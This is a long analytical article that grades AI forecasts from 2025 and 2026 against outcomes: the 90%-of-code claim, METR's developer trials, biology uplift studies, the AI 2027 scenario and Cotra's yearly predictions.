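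It may have come true since. Anthropic notes that the code-hosting site GitHub saw roughly a billion commits, or saved changes, in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. That is a yearly rate of about 14.3 billion. Suppose that people without AI still make a billion commits a year and that AI accounts for all the growth. AI's share would then be

(14.3 − 1) / 14.3 ≈ 93%.

Both assumptions are rough. Commits vary widely in size, automated accounts may make many of them, and a lot of software isn't on GitHub. Still, the calculation makes it quite plausible that AI's share of new code, by volume, passed 90% most of a year after Amodei's deadline.

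#### Code at Anthropic

Amodei later interpreted the prediction more narrowly. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that some people thought it was wrong but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude wrote 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

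There is a fairly good series of figures for Anthropic, though they don't all count the same thing.

| Date | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| before February 2025 | low single digits | lines merged into Anthropic's codebase |
| October 2025 | about 50% | merged lines (outside estimate) |
| early 2026 | 70–90% | code that teams wrote with Claude Code's help |
| May 2026 | over 80% | merged lines |
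| September 2026 | over 90% | contributions to the codebase |

The October estimate is from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The safety research group relied on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. It thought that a minority of teams had reached 90%, and that the whole company might be close if one also counted single-use scripts. But it argued that most people take "90% of the code" to mean code that programmers keep.

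The figure for early 2026 comes from Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, a product announcement for its coding agent. That figure counts code written with AI assistance, a looser standard than code written by AI. Individual engineers had used AI for more of their code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months.

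Anthropic's figure for May is deliberately conservative. Its system misses some of Claude's work, and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that programs generate automatically. The September figure comes from the company's share prospectus, which Europa Press describes in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

On the stricter count, Anthropic probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, about eight months to a year after the deadline. Redwood Research had guessed in October that it would take 9 to 15 months from the original statement. It took about 14 to 18 months, which is at best near the top of that range.

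Redwood also tried to turn the statement into a probability. If "three to six months" means a median of four and a half, Amodei was giving roughly a 65% chance that it would happen within six months. It didn't, so his Brier score is 0.65² = 0.42. That is poor, but much better than the 1 he would have scored if he had said he was certain.

Amodei's forecast that AI might write essentially all the code by March 2026 gets less attention. It fits Cherny's experience but not the company-wide figure of just over 80% two months later. Amodei said only that "we may be in a world" like that, and Redwood Research noted that people often quote him as if he had been sure.

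#### The work that matters

Taylor marked the prediction "false in the relevant sense", arguing that line counts are not a relevant measure. A company can raise AI's share of its code just by having AI generate a lot of code that is easy to produce.

It also takes an enormous speed-up in coding to produce a moderate speed-up in a job. If writing code takes up half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes

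1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8 times faster.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company suspected that the truth was somewhat lower.

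METR (2026) estimated the speed-up from the volume of code, using formulas that economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another. The estimate is between 2.75 and 2.91 if every line is equally valuable, and between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code. Both ranges could be too high, because AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same function, and some of the new code may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

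Europa Press reports that, according to the prospectus, the average engineer's daily volume in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. This figure and the earlier figure of eight times may use different kinds of average, but it is very hard to believe that useful work grew that much in a few months.

Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. A reader objected that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so such a small gain would mean that standards had dropped a long way. The reader expected at least a fourfold gain. By mid-2026 the best estimates were between those two guesses, but they apply to newer models, so they don't show that Redwood was wrong about 2025.

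Amodei's prediction had not come true by late 2026 on any reasonable version of the "work that matters" reading. People at Anthropic still decide what to build and which results to trust. In one test, the company took 127 moments from research sessions when a researcher had made a good decision about what to do next, and asked its models what they would do. An AI judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. But this reading is the least fair to Amodei, because he had said in the same answer that programmers would keep making those decisions for a while.

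### Forecasts that were right or too cautious

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's time horizon is a natural test of this prediction. The 50% horizon was about one hour in March 2025, so it had to double every five months, faster than the old trend, to reach eight hours by June 2026.

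Schrittwieser's prediction came true some months early. According to Anthropic's account of METR's results, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks about a year after earlier models could do one-hour tasks, and the Mythos preview then reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure at the time.

That figure is for a 50% success rate. At 80%, the horizon was only 3.1 hours in May 2026, too short for an employer who needed a full day's work done reliably. The forecast didn't specify a success rate, but METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, so it seems fair to call the prediction correct, though half of the eight-hour jobs would still fail.

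Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a more cautious forecast, which has so far been too slow. In 2025 he expected 50% horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years and to reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028. METR now puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to two working weeks (80 hours) by about May 2027, after log₂(80/27) ≈ 1.6 doublings.

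In 2025 OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. This was too cautious, as its models solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026.

Other forecasts for 2026 have failed, as those for 2025 did. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-model company Stability AI, said in 2025 that by 2026 AI would probably do any job on the other side of a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Anthropic's engineers are a counterexample. The forecasts that held up best were about a quantity that someone was already measuring, and most of those that failed were about whole jobs or intelligence in general.

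### Whether commercial interest explains the errors

Company leaders have a financial reason to promise rapid progress. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company and some of its shareholders offered shares worth an estimated $58 billion to $64 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the business plan as centered on AI that helps build better AI, without which Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals. A forecast that AI will soon write nearly all code could therefore help such a company attract investors.

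Taylor's 2025 list doesn't clearly suggest that money was the main cause, because people with nothing to sell did not obviously do better. Of the nine forecasts that overestimated AI progress, two came from the heads of leading AI companies, Musk and Amodei. A third came from Victor Taelin and was about his own project. At least five came from independent or pseudonymous commentators with no known AI model to promote, including Brundage, who warned that AI would become capable of causing a very serious incident.

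People with similar financial interests also disagree by years, although investors would presumably have preferred an early date from all of them. In 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AI that could invent important scientific hypotheses was three to five years away, well after Musk's date for superintelligence. Yann LeCun, while still at Meta, thought human-level AI would take a decade or two.

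None of this rules out the possibility that company interest biased the executives' forecasts. Taylor's list doesn't record how many forecasts each group made, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. The groups also aren't independent, because an enthusiast who hears from Altman and Amodei every week that AGI is near may be repeating them. In that case, the companies' interest could explain both groups' errors. Enthusiasts also have their own incentive to make bold predictions, which can attract followers on X.

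A correlation between running an AI company and optimism does not show which came first. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders had concluded by 2020 that models would keep improving with more computing power and data, while many others doubted it. He said this helped convince them that the technology needed to be built carefully. If his account is accurate, he founded a company partly because he expected rapid progress, though one would also expect a founder to give that account.

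Comparing Schrittwieser with Amodei is more useful, because both worked for Anthropic and made short-range forecasts in 2025. Schrittwieser correctly forecast a quantity with a published trend, while Amodei's forecast was loosely worded and did not come true by its deadline. Two forecasts can't prove much, but they are a reason to look at how someone reached a number before considering who employs them.

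Commercial interest may matter more after a forecast comes due than when it is made. Redwood Research was less troubled by Amodei's missed forecast than by his calling it "absolutely true" seven months later, when he had an incentive to seem both right and ahead. It worried that Anthropic would be equally slow to admit it if its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 proved wrong. Anthropic has been more careful in its written figures than Amodei has been in his remarks. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, but eight months later the company's count of merged lines was still only a little over 80%.

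## Forecasts collected before a controlled experiment

A forecast of an experiment's result leaves much less room to dispute what the forecaster meant than Amodei's forecast about code did. The researchers fix the question in advance, everyone predicts the same quantity, and the experiment measures it.

Experiments are especially useful for testing predictions about how much AI helps people with practical tasks. A programmer who finishes a job with AI can't know how long the job would have taken without it. A randomised trial assigns AI to people or jobs by chance, so any difference in results must come from the AI or from luck. But the finding holds only for the people, tasks and models in the trial.

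### METR's developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The participants were 16 programmers working on large open-source projects they had known for five years on average. They listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI on that job. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 246 jobs, averaging two hours each.

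METR measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so −50% would mean that AI halved the time. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, after giving them a detailed description of the trial.

| Who | Estimated change in time | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists, beforehand | −39% | −58 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, beforehand | −38% | −57 |
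| The developers, beforehand | −24% | −43 |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% | −39 |
| **Measured result** | **+19%** | |

All the forecasters expected AI to save time, but it made the work slower. The 95% confidence interval for the change in working time ran from +2% to +39%. Even if the true effect was +2%, the developers' forecast was 26 percentage points too optimistic.

The experts had some reason to be careful, because most could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer. They gave their answers as the time without AI divided by the time with it, and METR reduced the payment by the square of the error. An expert who predicted a 38% saving was in effect answering 1/0.62 = 1.61, when the right answer was 1/1.19 = 0.84, and so earned about

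$50 × (1 − 0.77²) ≈ $20.

Someone who predicted no effect at all would have earned about $49.

Earlier experiments may have misled the experts. Becker and colleagues cite two that had found time savings of 56% and 21% on artificial coding tasks, and the experts' average is about halfway between them. But the developers in METR's experiment were working on projects that averaged over a million lines of code, and the AI lacked their deep knowledge of those projects. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code.

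The developers' estimate afterwards is harder to excuse, because they had just done the work and still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. One possible reason is that some found working with AI less tiring and mistook this for working faster. People's own reports of how much AI helps them, such as the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff reported in 2026, are therefore weak evidence.

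The developers did know which jobs suited AI. AI didn't slow them down on jobs where they had predicted a time saving of at least a third, and it slowed them down most where they had predicted the least benefit. By contrast, the researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey were about right on how many tasks AI would achieve but poor at predicting which ones.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer tools (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

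METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI helped most.

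If the 18% saving is roughly right, the developers' original forecast of 24% was too early by a year or less. The experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% would still be too optimistic, or at the very edge of the interval. But ten people are too few to confirm the 18% figure, and the interval also includes no saving.

In May 2026 METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI helped them. They estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. They also estimated that it had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, at about the time METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people from the survey and measured speed rather than value. Still, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

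The respondents also forecast that by March 2027 AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable. Another survey could show whether they still believe this, but not whether the forecast is correct.

### A virology test that AI passed early

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach various levels of ability. The median respondent expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, after 2030.

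The Institute tested models with the biosecurity group SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, more than five years earlier than forecast.

AI may not have reached this level yet when the forecasters answered, over the winter of 2024–25. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* puts the achievement "in the months after they were surveyed". But OpenAI had shown an early version of o3 in December 2024, so the forecasters were wrong either about the present or about the next few months, and neither does much to excuse an error of five years.

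This case is a less clean test than METR's trial because the Institute decided to test the models only after seeing how important the experts thought this ability was. It had asked the experts about thirteen scenarios, and reported that AI had reached the ability described in one of them and probably in a second. Most experts had expected the abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so a correct forecast can't be confirmed for years, while one that is far too late can be shown wrong as soon as the ability arrives. Early results from such a list will therefore make forecasters look too cautious.

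### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks trying to complete biology tasks with almost no instruction. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The main measure was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks, one of which was keeping human cells alive and growing.

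The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions before the results were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median predictions for 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues had also made their own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Source of the estimate | Internet only | Internet and AI | Gain from AI (points) |
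|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Hong and colleagues' planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4** |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. Only five people succeeded without AI and four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

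Much of the error had nothing to do with AI, because the forecasters also overestimated how well beginners would do without it. The virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a novice. But if the forecasts are read as ratios, the virologists may have had a better idea of how much AI would help. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double it.

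The trial was too small to measure that ratio well. Hong and colleagues give an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every forecast in the table. The result is clearer in percentage points, where a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from −10 to +7 and excludes the 15 points that the forecasters expected.

AI probably helped somewhat. Among participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, though with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Most forecasters had expected a larger effect.

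### Test scores and practical help

These cases suggest that forecasters underestimated how soon models would score well on tests and overestimated how soon they would help people in practice. The contrast is sharpest in biology, because the novices could use o3, which had matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test more than five years earlier than forecast.

Both could plausibly happen because experts write the questions in such tests and know which details matter. A beginner may not know what to ask, or notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, 40% of the participants with AI never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The developers in METR's study had plenty of expertise, but the AI lacked information about the unwritten rules of their projects.

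Three results are a small sample, however, and two come from trials that finished by August 2025. Both trials also tested chatbots in settings where they were likely to struggle. One involved experts working on code they knew very well, and the other involved work that requires manual skill. Their surprising results probably made these trials better known than trials that came out as expected.

Test scores also arrived sooner than forecasters expected in the 2021 contest on MATH and the 2025 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro. But the AI Digest respondents were close on several benchmarks for 2025 and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so forecasters don't always underestimate scores.

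The overestimates of practical help may not be specific to AI either. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared forecasts with results for 66 research projects and found that people, on average, overestimate treatment effects. Expertise in the field didn't make forecasts more accurate. Someone who knew only this could have guessed that forecasters would overestimate AI's help in both trials, though perhaps not that the developers would slow down.

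Some evidence points the other way. The AI Digest respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue, which presumably depends on customers finding the products useful. They also underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI compares this miss to the one in the virology study. But the virology study measured how well a model answers questions, and OpenAI's rating is its judgement of its own product. Neither is as good a measure of practical help as a trial with people in a laboratory.

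Language models have also become more useful in practice since the two trials. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, participants had eight hours to make a program run faster using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. Since everyone had AI, the study doesn't show how either group would have done without it.

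METR also spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

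A repeat of the novice trial would be a better test of whether forecasters still expect too much. After learning the first result, the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents predicted that 7% of participants with AI would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. The middle half of their forecasts for 2026 models ran from 6% to 7.5%, a spread of about one person in a group of 77. They may have overcorrected, because models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, though better models won't necessarily improve a beginner's manual skill.

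## Scenarios and yearly forecasts graded by their authors

A scenario is a story about several years, so it contains dozens of forecasts that depend on one another. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote an account of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote what seemed most likely to follow in 2023, and continued this way to 2026.

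Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly. He asked anyone who later held the errors against him to show an equally detailed story they had written in 2021.

### The 2021 story

Most of the verdicts below follow *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo went through the story year by year.

| Year in the story | Claim | Outcome |
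|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | right |
| 2023 | Revenue is high enough to repay training costs within about a year | broadly right |
| 2024 | No company trains a substantially bigger model | disputed |
| 2024 | The hype fades and the chip shortage eases | wrong |
| 2024 | AI propaganda spreads widely online | mostly wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | happened in 2022 |
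| 2025 | Companies focus on letting models run longer before they answer, not on making them bigger | right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work | right |
| 2026 | The internet splits into territories with rival political censorship | wrong |

Kokotajlo's main success was predicting the order of events. Programs that predicted text became chatbots, then learned to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, then became agents. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was each time and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

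He wrongly expected companies to develop agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He also expected assistants to play video games with their users, but later realised that processing the images would cost far more than the feature could earn.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) is an outside review of 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Its author marked 19 as right, 9 as ambiguous or partly right, and 7 as wrong. (The review gives totals of 8 and 6 for the last two groups, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from 7 of 9 claims right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

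The reviewer also rated the difficulty of each of Kokotajlo's claims from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). Every claim marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

These grades are rough. The reviewer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on his next scenario. One of the successes the reviewer considered most impressive was the claim that no substantially bigger model would appear in 2024. Collier counted it as a miss because companies trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed.

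On propaganda, Kokotajlo conceded that he had "basically missed this", then added that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. The concession is more convincing than the qualification, because he had predicted visible results, including separate email services and social networks for rival political camps, and those did not appear.

The story is impressive, but people still discuss it in 2026 because so much of it came true, which is a selection effect. Nobody has collected the other detailed stories from 2021. A few of those might have been as accurate, and many probably were less accurate.

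### How to measure the pace of a scenario

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's AI systems take over all its coding in early 2027, then speed up research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

AI 2027 described faster progress than its authors expected, so a finding that reality is slower than the scenario matches their expectations. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, another of the scenario's authors put it at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about a one-in-five chance that progress would be at least that fast.

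To grade it, the authors use a pace multiplier, which is 1 if reality is on schedule and 0.5 if it is moving half as fast. The natural way to calculate it is

pace = time the scenario took to reach a value / time reality took to reach it.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months. Progress was therefore between 2/6 and 3/6 of the predicted pace, or 0.33 to 0.5, and the authors' own figure was 0.44.

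AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the first full set of results, published in February 2026.

| Measure | Scenario | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | slow |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly fast |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
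| 80% time horizon | two versions | METR's measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | authors' estimate | authors' estimate | 0.17 |

Overall, the authors estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, models gained only 2.5 of the 13 points the scenario had predicted by the middle of the year. The authors thought most of the scenario's descriptive claims were on schedule but gave no count. Some of those claims were easy to get right. One was that companies would have written rules for how their models should behave, which was already true when the scenario was published.

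#### The graphing error

The time horizon has two scores because of a mistake in a graph that the authors shared in 2025. Their statistical model produced many possible paths for the 80% time horizon. The actual time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path that led to fully automated coding in March 2027. The published curve mistakenly rose faster than that path, and the actual time horizon was growing at only 0.66 times that curve's pace.

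The authors disclosed both figures, but a strict grader should use 0.66, because the graph is what readers saw and could have relied on. The 1.04 is still useful for judging how good the model behind the scenario was.

The scenario's time horizon now looks too high. By the end of 2026, a typical path in the 2025 model reaches a horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at an 80% success rate. METR's November figure was 27 hours at most, even at the less demanding 50% success rate.

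#### One average from fifteen measures

The 65% also depends on how the authors combined 15 predictions. They averaged first within categories, such as revenue or benchmarks, and then across the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The authors preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than direct signs of ability. Their argument is reasonable and led them to the lower result, but someone with different priorities could report 84% from the same spreadsheet.

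The blog Second Thoughts made the opposite objection. Its reviewer thought AI's effect on AI research mattered most, because the whole second half of the scenario depends on it. Progress there was at only 17% of the predicted pace.

Kokotajlo replied that this figure was misleading. After publication, the authors had decided that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Their estimate of this help for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start. The formula therefore shows almost no progress through the scenario, even if AI's help grew as fast as they predicted.

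Kokotajlo is right that the 17% figure is weak evidence about the rate of growth. But the reviewer's point still holds, because a scenario in which AI takes over research depends on how much AI helps with research, and in February the authors believed it was helping much less than they had forecast.

The authors used the 65% figure to adjust their dates. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives about 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 51 months (33/0.65) and arrive in mid-2029. They then moved the date to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

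### Faster in August, ahead in November

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the pace to between 70% and 90% in August. Part of the rise was real, since company valuations had by then roughly caught up with the scenario. But the update also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted and the August figure isn't directly comparable with February's.

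They also reported new misses. They had predicted in the scenario that China's government would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not seem to have happened. Their largest error was in forecasting how many people would name AI as an important issue in a particular survey. They wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier.

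The next evidence was METR's November study of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's central estimate of the company's progress as 1.9 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, the speed-up due to AI is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

This matches the figure that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took from the study. They concluded that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Since 19 months had passed, the pace on this measure would be (19 + 5)/19 ≈ 1.3 times the scenario's. In February, the pace on a closely related measure had been 0.17.

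AI's contribution can't have grown that steadily or been measured that well. Both numbers are based on estimates of something nobody observes directly. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share is still 80%, its contribution would be between 1.2 and 2.6 times.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The same authors have also revised their expected dates several times. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is defined the same way but for the whole research staff, so it is a higher standard.

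| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| around January 2026 | automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The April dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November all the authors thought the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

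Other forecasters moved in the same directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares people who had published at least two dated forecasts. During 2025, only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his forecast earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

#### Whether they overreacted

News can push a good forecaster's estimate either way, so reversals are normal and not mistakes in themselves. But the probability a forecaster gives an event today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give it next month. Otherwise, they already have a reason to change their estimate. FutureSearch's author admitted to having a feeling about which way the next change would go, which is a sign of not having updated enough.

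Overreaction shows up as too much movement in total. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the squared changes in probability should add up to p(1 − p) on average by the time the question resolves. Ryan Greenblatt provides a case with numbers. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. The expected total from 15% is

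0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13,

and his change used up about 0.15² ≈ 0.02 of it. He could make nearly six changes of that size before the total looked excessive, and even then a single forecast would prove little.

Greenblatt also identified his mistake. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times longer. A forecaster who can name the mistaken number is more likely to be responding to evidence than to mood, though Greenblatt still called his own probabilities unstable.

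The 2025 move to later dates looks less justified. In August 2025, Greenblatt lowered his chance of early automation in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, partly because progress had not been unusually fast. But Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that GPT-5 disappointed the public but fell almost exactly on the existing trend. On Epoch AI's combined index of about 40 benchmarks, progress sped up two- to threefold in September 2024 and continued at that pace. Other analyses show a smaller acceleration, but none shows a slowdown in late 2025.

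Some forecasters had a good reason to expect faster progress than the trend, and when it didn't come, they should have lowered their estimates. Others probably moved their dates later more out of disappointment than because of data. Even Todd (2026) judged in October 2026, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that his March 2025 figures for the end of 2026 had been too low.

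The November 2026 revision by Lifland and colleagues is the hardest to judge. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more by then, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive. If METR's findings were ten times as likely with a real speed-up as without one, the odds would rise from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of only 29%.

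Lifland and colleagues instead treated METR's estimate as correct and kept only the versions of their model that matched it. This gave a date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Their simpler extrapolations, some of which didn't depend on METR's estimate, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

A large revision was justified. The authors think the model behind the 4% was wrong, though they couldn't settle on why, so the 4% was a poor reason to doubt new evidence. But the revision's exact size depends heavily on one study whose main figure for AI's share was a guess.

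### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's yearly forecasts are easier to score because they give probabilities and a deadline. In January 2026 she published a new set on Planned Obsolescence, after reviewing her forecasts for 2025. Those had been too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. Like most respondents to the AI Digest survey, she had greatly underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting a yearly rate of about $17 billion.

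Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. The record in January was 4 hours and 49 minutes, so she expected it to double about every five months. She soon thought her forecast was too low, but METR's November figure nearly matched it.

Her revenue forecast may be too low for a second year. She expected $110 billion, with an 80th percentile of $300 billion. In July Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion, though Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's growth had slowed.

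Cotra also chose two tasks in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. In August she scored these forecasts on Planned Obsolescence.

| Area | Task at 80% | August | Task at 20% | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | met | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player | not met |
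| Logistics | a child's party for about 20 | unclear | a wedding for 100 | not met |
| Video | a coherent four-minute film | close | a ten-minute film fit for a festival | not met |
| Game design | a passable two-hour visual novel | probably met | ten hours of a first-rate text adventure, or an excellent visual novel | not met |
| Mathematics | the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | met | a paper fit for a top journal | ambiguous |

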